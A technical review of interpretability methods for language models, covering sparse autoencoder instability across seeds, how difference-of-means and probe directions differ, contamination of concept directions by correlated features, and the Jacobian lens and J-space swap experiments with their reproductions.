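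The result does not contradict their theorem, which applies only when the reconstruction error is small. The five-step SAE left an error of 0.148 on Pythia, about 15% of the squared length of the activations. More fundamentally, the synthetic data are sparse sums of 4,096 fixed directions, but nobody has shown that Pythia's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions.

Overlap between directions seems to explain less of the problem. On Pythia, the penalty lowered the measure of departure from the RIP from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value of about 0.10 expected for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, yet the code overlap fell from 0.631 to 0.526. The penalty did improve the code overlap for orthogonal matching pursuit, from 0.398 to 0.472.

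More stable SAEs were not clearly more useful either. TopK and AbsTopK scored almost the same at identifying known concepts in Pythia (0.909 and 0.906), and TopK was better at removing spurious correlations.

### What changes from run to run

The features an SAE learns depend on the random seed, which sets its starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 directions on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reported an average similarity of 0.80 between matched directions for TopK SAEs. These numbers measure different things, because an average can be high even if many pairs fall short of the threshold for a match.

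In the most detailed study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 directions, on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

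The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features.

The unstable directions differed between runs but spanned similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic features confined to a low-dimensional subspace, where SAEs recovered the subspace but not the features. Chemists would call this rotational ambiguity. The similarity between subspaces in GPT-2 is less striking than it sounds, because the unstable directions had an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space, and any two subspaces that large overlap a good deal.

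Peng and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call the recovery principle. If a network has more features than the SAE has directions, a well-trained SAE should recover the most common features first. Larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones.

They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 directions had matches in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different kinds of text, 26% to 59% of features matched. PCA directions mostly had no matches, and never more than 15% of them matched. The low frequency of the unstable features in GPT-2 also fits this account.

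Agreement on common features is weaker comfort for a safety audit, which may be looking for something that rarely happens.

### Good reconstruction without the right features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether SAEs find the directions used to generate a set of activations. Each activation had 100 coordinates and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. The researchers gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

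When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions. One of these, BatchTopK, limits the number of active directions across a batch instead of for each input, and it matched only 3 directions with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the 3,200.

TopK found the directions, so the data contained enough information to find them. The other designs failed because of how they enforce sparsity or how training proceeds, not because the problem had no unique answer. Their failure is also compatible with the theorem of Nelson and colleagues, which applies only when the reconstruction error is small. An SAE that leaves a third of the variance unexplained does not meet that condition.

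In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them for the most common features. The features occurred independently of one another, whereas related concepts in language tend to occur together.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that could learn very little. One kept its directions frozen at random values. Another could adjust them but had to keep each within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start. On Gemma-2-2B, the second version came close to the trained SAEs:

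| Test | Trained SAE | Directions kept near random start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A direction can move substantially and still have a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, but after moving this far it can have a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. The near-random SAEs may therefore have learned a good deal.

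The fully frozen version is a cleaner test, and it did worse. It explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. But in one comparison it matched the trained SAE at finding concepts, with both scoring 0.70. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will match a concept by chance, so success on that test is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

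### Keeping the directions close to the data

Some researchers try to stabilise SAEs by restricting the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones and had fewer unstable features.

An archetypal SAE restricts the dictionary by keeping every direction within the convex hull of the activations, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. *Archetypal SAE* writes the dictionary as WA, where the rows of A are activations and each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. To save computation, the researchers replaced the activations with 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance outside the hull.

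In a test on DINOv2 with 2,000 directions, the similarity between runs was 0.927 for the relaxed version and 0.542 for TopK. Both explained about 89% of the variance.

Even if the restriction causes this gain, which *Ablating Archetypes* disputes, the gain applies only to the dictionary. The coherence rose from 0.728 to 0.973, so at least two directions were almost parallel, and an encoder could easily use one in place of the other. *Archetypal SAE* does not measure whether the coefficients agree between runs.

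The most similar methods in chemistry are pure-pixel methods, which look for samples that contain only one component and take their spectra as the component spectra. The archetypal restriction is looser, because it allows averages, but it also depends on such samples existing. In the three mixtures, no sample contains the second substance alone, and its true spectrum lies outside the cone of non-negative combinations of the samples. The restriction therefore excludes it and leaves the third mixture, (4, 3, 2), as the nearest candidate. Pure activations may not exist either if dozens of features are active on every token.

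The restriction did help where the researchers knew what the images contained. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether each kind of object had a feature that detected it. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE was right 95% of the time and TopK 81%. Because most objects are missing from any one collage, a detector that never fired would be right 56% to 80% of the time, which makes TopK's score look poor and the archetypal SAE's advantage more impressive. However, whole objects in a collage are easier to separate than the features of a language model.

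### When an autoencoder must find the true sources

*Convex Efficient Coding* gives an exact condition for one kind of non-negative autoencoder to recover the true components. The autoencoder must reproduce the data perfectly while keeping its weights and squared coefficients small. The directions must be linearly independent and fewer than the coordinates, which excludes overcomplete dictionaries.

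Subtract each source's average and plot every sample as a point, with one axis per source. The autoencoder recovers the sources if and only if the convex hull of these points contains the ellipsoid

xᵀF⁻¹x = 1

and the two touch only along the axes. The matrix F depends on how the sources vary together, on their smallest values, and on the angles between their directions. *Convex Efficient Coding* calls this condition tight scattering.

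Suppose two uncorrelated sources each range from −1 to 1 and have perpendicular directions of unit length. The ellipsoid is then a circle of radius 1, and the outcome depends on the shape that the samples fill:

- A square contains the circle and touches it only on the axes, so the autoencoder finds the true sources.
- A disc touches the circle everywhere, so any rotated pair of axes does equally well.
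- A diamond with its corners on the axes does not contain the circle, and the autoencoder chooses axes parallel to the diamond's sides.

In the last case, every run gives the same wrong answer. The sufficiently scattered condition for non-negative factorisation compares the data with a fixed cone, but this ellipsoid depends on the directions. Overlap between directions can therefore either cause the autoencoder to mix sources or prevent it from doing so.

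For ordinary SAEs, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the optimal solution generally does not recover all the true features, because some shrink or vanish. The optimum is unique and correct if the features are extremely sparse. According to Dorrell, the proof also requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. This limits the dictionary to twice as many directions as there are dimensions, or 1,536 directions in 768 dimensions.

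Features that form a hierarchy are a harder case. Dorrell proves that, with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another is active. If a network had a direction for animals and a direction for dogs, and the dog direction was active only when the animal direction was, the SAE would have to replace the pair, for example with one feature for dogs and one for other animals.

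Peng and colleagues predict that sufficiently large SAEs recover both the general and the specific feature. They tested this on word prefixes, places and species. Recovery at every level was best in SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 directions. Some general features disappeared as the SAEs grew, then came back at larger sizes.

The two results depend on different objectives. Dorrell's penalty falls when the SAE merges two coefficients into one, while Peng and colleagues only limit how many directions are active, so merging doesn't help until an input reaches the limit. So whether "animal" appears in a dictionary can depend on how the researcher enforces sparsity, even when the network and the data are the same.

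## Where do reference directions for activations come from, and how pure are they?

Researchers cannot measure a concept on its own the way a chemist measures a pure substance, so they compare activations for texts that contain the concept with activations for texts that do not. Different methods of comparison estimate different things, and some of the resulting directions do not belong in a decomposition.

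### Substitutes for a pure sample

The simplest method is to take the difference of means between the two groups of activations, which cancels whatever the groups share on average. Another is to train a probe to tell the groups apart and use its weights as the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the difference of means depends only on the two averages, while a logistic regression probe uses all the training activations to find the direction that best separates the groups.

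For a property with several values, the analyst can get a direction for each value by subtracting the overall average activation from the average for that value. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary that Makelov and colleagues built this way for GPT-2 Small, using a task whose relevant properties earlier research had identified. But averages miss some properties, such as one that moves activations by d in half of the texts and by −d in the other half, because the two shifts cancel out.

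The closest equivalent to measuring a pure substance comes from Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. They insert a concept such as "black hole" into an otherwise fixed prompt. The prompt tells the model to remember the concept, then states that the capital of France is Paris. They record the activations on the sentence about Paris, subtract the background at each position, and average what is left.

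They also derive a limit on the error. If the unwanted remainder is a tenth as long as the concept's own contribution, the estimated direction is wrong by at most about 11 degrees. To test the method, they split 500 words into fragments, such as "air" and "port", and matched the resulting vectors against 500 reference directions from the Jacobian lens, which links activations to the words a model is likely to produce later. In five models, 98.0% to 99.8% of the vectors matched the right word, compared with at most 66.8% for vectors based on the fragments alone. But a vector can contain other concepts and still pass this test, as long as it is closer to its own word's reference direction than to the other 499.

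### Why the best detector is the wrong reference

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. A concept contributes c(1, 0), where c is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. An unrelated feature contributes d(1, 1), where d varies independently around zero with a variance of 1:

h = c(1, 0) + d(1, 1)

The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the concept's true direction up to scale, but it makes a mediocre detector. The first coordinate of h is c + d, and if d is normally distributed, the sign of this sum matches c in only 84% of texts. The direction (1, −1) is a perfect detector, because the first coordinate minus the second is c. This direction is perpendicular to the unrelated feature, which removes d, but it is 45 degrees away from the direction along which the network writes the concept.

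Only the writing direction corresponds to a pure spectrum, because the model D = CSᵀ sums multiples of what each component contributes. The detecting direction corresponds to the weights that a chemist uses to cancel the other spectra. If an analyst mistakenly puts the detecting direction (1, −1) into S and subtracts the correct amount of it, the remainder is d(1, 1) + c(0, 1), which still contains the concept.

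*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the general relation between a concept's writing direction v and its best linear detector. If the concept varies independently of everything else, the detector is proportional to Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The two directions coincide if the activations vary equally in every direction. An analyst who has only a detector w can recover the writing direction as Σw. In the example, Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by the detector (1, −1) gives the writing direction (1, 0).

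An SAE contains both kinds of direction. Fel and colleagues note that its encoder detects features and its decoder writes them, so an analyst who wants a reference from an SAE should take it from the decoder. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) makes the same distinction for image models. The detecting direction locates a concept in an image, and the writing direction predicts how the output changes with the amount of the concept.

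Trained networks show the same difference between the two methods. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) inserted known concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and measured how each insertion changed the activations. In every convolutional layer of the image classifier VGG16, the difference of means was closer to this change than a probe's weights were, but the probe was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

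Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They used the family of directions

(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ_W is the covariance within each class. A small λ corrects strongly for the covariance, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. The best detectors ranked a random text with the concept above a random text without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of means.

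The order reversed when the directions were used for steering. Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each edit so that all directions disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best detector changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, a direction between the two had 27% to 56% more effect than the difference of means. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the directions were estimated from texts that matched those used for steering.

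The difference of means doesn't always steer best. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles conflicting instructions, such as one asking for JSON and another for plain text. The difference of means separated the cases best, but steering along it scored 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering along the average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, scored 0.530. The difference of means may have steered worse because it also contained something other than the choice between instructions.

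### How correlated concepts contaminate a reference

The difference of means equals the writing direction only if the concept varies independently of everything else in the labelled texts. Suppose the true direction is r, and another component q occurs at strength 1 in 80% of the texts with the concept and in 20% of those without it. If the concept also has strength 1 when present, the difference of means is r + 0.6q. In general, the estimate is

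r′ = r + aq

where a is the average amount of q in texts with the concept minus the average amount in texts without it.

Now suppose an activation contains c units of r and d units of q, and the analyst fits it with r′ and the correct q. Substituting r = r′ − aq gives

h = cr + dq = cr′ + (d − ac)q

The coefficient of the contaminated reference is therefore correct. The error, −ac, appears in the coefficient of q and grows with the amount of r. For a = 0.6:

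| True amount of r | True amount of q | Fitted amount of r′ | Fitted amount of q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −0.2 |

Every row reproduces the activation exactly, so the residual is zero even where the coefficients are wrong. If the analyst requires non-negative coefficients, the last two rows leave a residual, but the second row still fits exactly, with less than half the true amount of q.

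When q is the only unknown component, the complementarity theorem gives it a unique profile up to scale, but using r′ in place of r makes that profile d − ac instead of the correct d. Target testing can't detect the error, because r′ is a weighted sum of two directions that are both in the data.

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* how contaminated a reference direction can be. They estimated a direction for grammatical number from sentences in which 95% of the singular subjects were in simple constructions and 95% of the plural ones had a relative clause. At layer 10 of GPT-2, the difference of means classified 93.3% of similar test sentences correctly. When the test sentences reversed the correlation, its accuracy fell to 6.0%, and the accuracy of a logistic regression probe fell to 19.2%. A classifier based only on relative clauses would drop from 95%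 accuracy to 5%, so the difference of means was responding almost entirely to sentence structure.

This direction still contained some grammatical number. Editing activations along it made GPT-2 favour the opposite verb form in sentences without the correlation, which editing along the logistic regression direction did not do. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that a direction is pure.

### Attempts to purify a direction

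Karlekar and colleagues propose CARE, a method that needs a label for each text's context as well as for the concept. It trains one direction that all contexts share and a separate, perpendicular correction for each context. A classifier uses the sum of the two, and an optional penalty applies when the shared direction works better in some contexts than in others.

With the correlation reversed, the shared direction scored 84.5% on the GPT-2 task. In 28 of 30 comparisons across grammatical number, harmful requests and toxicity, the best detector was CARE, either with or without its correction. But for harmful requests at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, the better of the two versions was right only 44.5% of the time after the reversal.

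Karlekar and colleagues also built artificial data with a known structure, using real GPT-2 activations as noise. Swapping the corrections between contexts hardly affected accuracy when the shared direction carried the whole concept, but lowered it sharply when the contexts represented the concept in conflicting ways. In the second case, an analyst would need a different reference for each context.

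CARE trains its directions as classifiers, so even a clean shared direction detects a concept but can't yet serve as a reference. Multiplying it by the covariance matrix gives the writing direction only if the matrix is computed from texts in which the concepts vary independently. Otherwise, the multiplication adds q back in.

An analyst with labels for both concept and context can also compute a difference of means within each context and average the results. For GPT-2, this means comparing singular with plural subjects separately among simple sentences and among sentences with relative clauses. Comparing within each context removes the contribution of sentence structure, but contaminants that nobody has labelled remain.

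In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) start with difference-of-means directions for many concepts and adjust them together, penalising any overlap. In photographs of celebrities, neckties often occur with moustaches, and editing images with the original "necktie" direction added moustaches and eyeglasses as well as the tie. The corrected direction added the tie with much less change to the rest of the image. The corrected directions were almost perpendicular to one another and detected their concepts nearly as well as the originals, but too strong a penalty sharply reduced detection.

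In a second test, the researchers added timestamps mainly to photographs of blond people, and often added a white box to the same images. The classifier learned to use the timestamp as a shortcut. Removing the original timestamp direction from its activations reduced accuracy on clean images, because the direction overlapped with other concepts. Removing the corrected direction suppressed the shortcut without reducing accuracy on clean images.

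This remedy assumes that the true directions are perpendicular, an assumption chemists would never make about pure spectra. If r and q have unit length and a cosine of 0.3, making r perpendicular to q gives r − 0.3q, a contaminated reference with a = −0.3. Each unit of r in an activation then adds a false 0.3 units to q's coefficient. Under superposition, many feature directions must overlap at least slightly, so making references perpendicular can contaminate ones that were pure.

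### Checks before fixing a reference

A reference direction should first transfer to contexts that weren't used to estimate it, preferably ones where the suspected correlations are absent or reversed. Karlekar and colleagues applied their directions for harmful requests to WildGuard, a separate collection of prompts. In Gemma-2B, CARE's shared direction classified 79.7% of the prompts correctly, compared with 66.5% for the best competing method.

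However, classification accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a writing direction, because even a perfect writing direction can be a mediocre detector. It is better to estimate the direction separately in several contexts and compare the results. An analyst who also has an accurate direction for a suspected contaminant q can measure the contamination directly, using texts in which the two concepts vary independently. If r′ is pure, the fitted amount of q should not depend on the fitted amount of r′. If it instead falls by 0.6 for every extra unit of r′, then a is 0.6.

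The second check is to edit the activations, because a probe can detect information that the network never uses. Makelov and colleagues applied three tests to their GPT-2 dictionary, which passed them all:

- Rebuilding the activations from the dictionary preserved the model's performance on the task.
- Removing the dictionary's contribution destroyed that performance.
- Changing two coefficients had the same effect as substituting the activation from a suitably altered text.

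A contaminated reference r′ can pass the first two tests, because r′ and q span the same plane as r and q. The third test is harder to pass, because adding one unit of r′ also adds a units of q. Analysts should therefore measure both the intended change and side effects on related concepts, such as the unwanted moustaches.

Finally, an edit along the reference should have a larger effect than an equally disruptive edit along a random direction. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The share of these questions that the models declined to answer rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction. The same control showed that another apparent effect was not real. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the wrong answers to questions that the model had answered correctly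 in another attempt, but random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%.

Random directions are a weak control for purity, though. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to both r and the contaminant q, so an edit along r + 0.6q will usually have a much larger effect than an edit along a random vector. An edit along q alone is a better control because it shows how much of the effect the contaminant could have caused.

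## What have decompositions with known directions shown so far?

A direction estimated from labelled texts also picks up whatever else those texts have in common. The closest existing example of a large dictionary fixed in advance is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which needs no labels because it computes directions from how activations affect a model's output. The dictionary has one direction for every token in the vocabulary of Anthropic's Claude models, and the paper describes activations as sums of a few of these directions.

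### How the Jacobian lens builds its directions

Let h be an activation at one layer and token, and let z be an activation near the end of the network, at the same token or a later one. A small change in h changes z, and the Jacobian matrix ∂z/∂h records how fast each coordinate of z responds to each coordinate of h. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over token positions and 1,000 stretches of text, which gives one matrix J per layer. They then multiply it by the unembedding matrix W, which the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token:

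L = WJ

Each row of L is the lens vector of one token. Its dot product with h estimates how strongly h pushes the model towards producing that token, now or later, in an average context. The older logit lens multiplies h by W without J and works well only in late layers.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranks "spider" highly in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this "spider" component to answer, the researchers fitted the activation with the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" by least squares, then swapped the two coefficients and left the rest of the activation unchanged. This changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar two-step questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time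 in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Lens vectors, however, show what the later layers respond to, so they are closer to detectors than to writing directions and are not equivalent to pure spectra. Gurnee and colleagues show that if activations were normally distributed, the average gradient of a token's probability would equal Σ⁻¹ times the covariance between the activation and that probability, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This has the same form as the best linear detector, Σ⁻¹v, for a concept with writing direction v. Real activations are not normally distributed, so the match is only approximate, but it suggests that multiplying lens vectors by Σ might make them better references.

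There is other evidence that the lens vectors are imperfect. In the middle layers, the next MLP block amplifies them up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, so they affect the network's computation. But in some of these layers, it amplifies them less than it amplifies the SAE directions that align most closely with a few lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens only partly captures the directions the network uses.

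### J-space and the choice of sparsity

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has coordinates, and in the middle layers the lens vectors span most or all of the space. Without a further restriction, an analyst could therefore write almost any activation as a weighted sum of lens vectors in infinitely many ways, with almost no residual.

Gurnee and colleagues restrict the sum to k lens vectors with non-negative coefficients, where k is usually at most 25. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. Each choice of k vectors gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. The J-space component of an activation is the point in this set nearest to the activation. They approximate this point with gradient pursuit, which adds one vector at a time.

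The residual depends on k. For the activation (1, 1) and the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the best fit with k = 1 uses the third direction and leaves 2% of the activation's squared length unexplained. With k = 2, two different pairs of directions give a residual of zero, so the decomposition determines the J-space component but not which directions are active.

To choose k, the researchers add lens vectors until the next one improves the fit by less than a random direction would. Chemists similarly use singular values to choose the number of components. The median k is about 25 in the middle layers. With k set this way, the lens vectors never explain more than 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions explain.

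Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as room for a few dozen concepts. The experiments suggest fewer, because several lens vectors can describe one idea. After the model had read only the word "shark", the top tokens in the lens included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When it read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them were near the top at any point across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in a single layer.

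The coefficients of individual tokens are probably not unique either. A vocabulary contains "limit", "Limit" and "limits" as separate tokens, and their lens vectors are likely to be close together. If even one pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.9, the coherence condition guarantees unique coefficients only when a single vector is active. Non-negativity may rule out some alternative solutions, but a group of related tokens is still more trustworthy than the exact coefficient of any one of them.

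The formal definition of J-space doesn't resolve this, because it counts two dictionaries as close if they leave similar residuals on typical activations, even if they share no vectors. That is a sensible way to compare how much two dictionaries can describe, but chemists would see two different sets of components that fit equally well as the problem to be solved.

J-space is also an incomplete example of partial supervision, because the analyst fits the known directions but learns nothing about the others. The complementarity theorem isn't useful here, because if the known directions span the whole space, any weights that cancel them all also cancel the signal.

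### What the swap tests show

Gurnee and colleagues also split independently estimated concept vectors into a J-space part and a remainder. To estimate the vectors for the first test, they recorded activations after prompts of the form "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. As they had with "spider" and "ant", they swapped the chosen item for another, using either the lens vectors or one part of the concept vectors.

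The second test used two-step questions. Its concept vectors came from prompts that implied in different ways the same unspoken answer to the first step.

| | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lens vectors in the J-space part | 16 | 25 |
| Share of the concept vector's variance | 6–7% (median) | about 10–15% |
| What counts as success | New item among the five likeliest outputs | New answer is the likeliest output |
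| Success with the lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Success with the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success with the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coefficients held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

A detector can overlap only slightly with the writing direction of the same concept, so the 6–7% does not mean that 93% of a concept vector has nothing to do with the concept. If the detector and the writing direction are 45 degrees apart, the detector captures half of the writing direction's squared length, and the angle can be much larger in thousands of dimensions.

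The share should also be compared with what random directions would capture. In a space of 8,000 dimensions, the best 16 of 100,000 random directions would capture roughly 3% of any vector. The 10% limit for whole activations already excludes the contribution of random directions, but the 6–7% figure doesn't appear to.

The 88% result mostly confirms that the method works as designed, because the lens vectors are built to predict which words the model will output. The 59% result is more informative because the concept vectors came from average activations rather than the lens. In most trials, a small part of each vector was enough to move the new item into the model's five most likely outputs.

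The 5% partly results from how the researchers made the split. A least-squares fit leaves a remainder that is perpendicular to the vectors it used. If the word's own lens vector is among the 16, the remainder has almost no average first-order effect on that word's score. The experiment still adds evidence, because a large change could have had an effect through the network's nonlinear steps or in particular contexts, and it rarely did. In a related test, adding the remainder to the activations rarely made the model report the concept, even at several times the strength.

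The two-step questions are a better test because the model has to produce something other than the concept being exchanged. If the researchers replace China with France, the model must then work out a different capital or language. Exchanging the J-space part produced the new answer about twice as often as exchanging the remainder, even though the J-space part accounts for much less of the variance. Exchanging the remainder still succeeded in more than a quarter of trials, but this fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the J-space coefficients from changing. This suggests that later layers recompute the concept from the remainder and then write it into J-space.

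Other tasks do not seem to depend on J-space. The researchers gave the model eight passages and replaced the lens vector for each passage's language with the vector for another language. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another experiment, removing the ten strongest lens vectors at every token across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly changed accuracy on multiple-choice and sentiment tests. A list of J-space coefficients can therefore omit information that the model is using.

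The references also work much better for some concepts than for others. When the researchers swapped one country for another in questions about capitals, languages and similar facts, the model gave the expected answer in 42 of 48 trials, but when they swapped number words, it did so in none of 48. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or its directions for them may differ from the lens vectors.

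### Reviews and reproductions

Gurnee and colleagues compare J-space to the global workspace, a theory of how information in the brain becomes available for speech and reasoning. According to *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article that includes a small experiment, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache consider the results strong evidence that language models make some information globally available in this way. J-space could make information globally available even if its coefficients were not unique, because many parts of the network could read the same signal however an analyst divided it among tokens.

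*J-Space* applied the lens to Google's Gemma 3 4B with a version of the spider question. "Spiders" was the lens's top token in layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The article did not repeat the exchange on this model.

*JLence*, a reproduction run on a single Mac, tested four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and reproduced five of six main findings. When Gemma-2-9b was asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, the lens put "Paris" in first place six layers earlier than the logit lens did. Replacing France with China also changed the answers about capital, language, continent and currency.

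As a control, *JLence* applied the same France–China exchange to a question about Germany, which should have left the answer unchanged. On Qwen2.5-7B, the answer didn't change, and the probability of "Beijing" stayed near 0.005. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9b, the answer changed from "Berlin", with a probability of 0.58, to "Beijing", with a probability of 0.72. One explanation is that the reference vector for France overlaps with those for other European countries, so the fit attributes part of an activation about Germany to France, much as fitting a spectrum with only one dye's reference attributes part of another dye's signal to the first.

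The sixth finding, that J-space matters for reasoning but not for routine tasks, did not reproduce. Removing 40 J-space directions from Gemma-2-9b reduced scores on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing random directions reduced them by 31.8%. On routine tasks, removing random directions reduced scores more than removing J-space directions did. Exchanging Spanish for French also made the smaller models continue the passage in French.

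*JLence* attributes the difference to model size, which is plausible, but the effect of size is hard to separate from that of the method. On Gemma, *JLence* removed the same 40 directions from every activation, whereas Anthropic's researchers chose ten for each token. A version that chose directions for each token also failed to reproduce the finding, but only on the two smaller Qwen models. *JLence* did not repeat the split into a J-space part and a remainder, so its results don't bear on the 59% and 5% figures.

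### Fixing some directions and leaving the rest free

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, align the first few components of an image model's activations with labelled concepts. With the centred activations as the rows of Z and the labels as the columns of Y, they look for perpendicular unit directions S₁ that make

‖ZS₁ − Y‖²

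small. They then fill the rest of the space with any set of perpendicular directions.

Their formula for S₁ uses the singular vectors of ZᵀY. For a single yes-or-no label, this gives the difference of means, rescaled to unit length, so the direction inherits any contamination from correlated concepts. (The formula minimises the stated error only if the activations vary equally in every direction. Otherwise, the best solution leans towards a detector.)

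Because all the directions are assumed to be perpendicular, an analyst can't mix known directions into the unknown ones, and the coefficients of the known concepts are unique. Superposition would violate that assumption. The unknown directions are not unique. With 768 coordinates and 10 labelled concepts, the remaining 758 directions can rotate among themselves in 286,903 independent ways without changing the fit. The labels determine the remaining subspace but provide no information about the concepts in it.

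Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, offer a way to choose such a rotation. They study CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in the same space. Their method, Varimax, rotates the singular vectors until each image has a few large coefficients and many small ones. It recovers the true components, up to order and sign, if their coefficients are independent and have heavier tails than a normal distribution. An analyst could apply the same rotation to the directions that Bender and colleagues leave free. But related concepts tend to occur together, which violates the independence assumption, and Varimax still requires the directions to be perpendicular.

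Zhao and colleagues also examine the opposite approach, in which every direction is fixed. An earlier method, SpLiCE, does this by writing CLIP activations as sparse sums of directions for words. Zhao and colleagues show that a fixed vocabulary that doesn't match the true concepts can leave a reconstruction error that no choice of coefficients removes. The fit may also substitute words in the vocabulary for a missing concept, and then some of the error is in the coefficients instead of the residual.

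The Jacobian lens has the same limitation. "Blackmail" is not a single token in Claude's vocabulary, so the lens shows only the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged activations from passages that stop just before it, subtracted the average for the other words, and multiplied the result by Σ⁻¹. Using these vectors to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake* changed the nationality in the answer from Russian to German. The larger vocabulary covers more concepts but makes the dictionary more overcomplete. The new vectors are also detectors rather than writing directions, because of the factor Σ⁻¹.

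### Training an SAE on what is left

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *RESAE*, subtract a known part before training. An activation in a later layer contains much of what was already present in an earlier one. They predict the later activation h′ from the earlier activation h with a linear map A and a constant c, then train an SAE on the difference:

r = h′ − (Ah + c)

The tests used Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B, with 65,536 directions per SAE. On Pythia, the new SAEs explained less of the original activations' variance than ordinary ones (78–86% compared with 82–90%), but their directions overlapped less. With 80 active directions, the average cosine between each direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.189 in the new SAEs and 0.222 in the ordinary ones.

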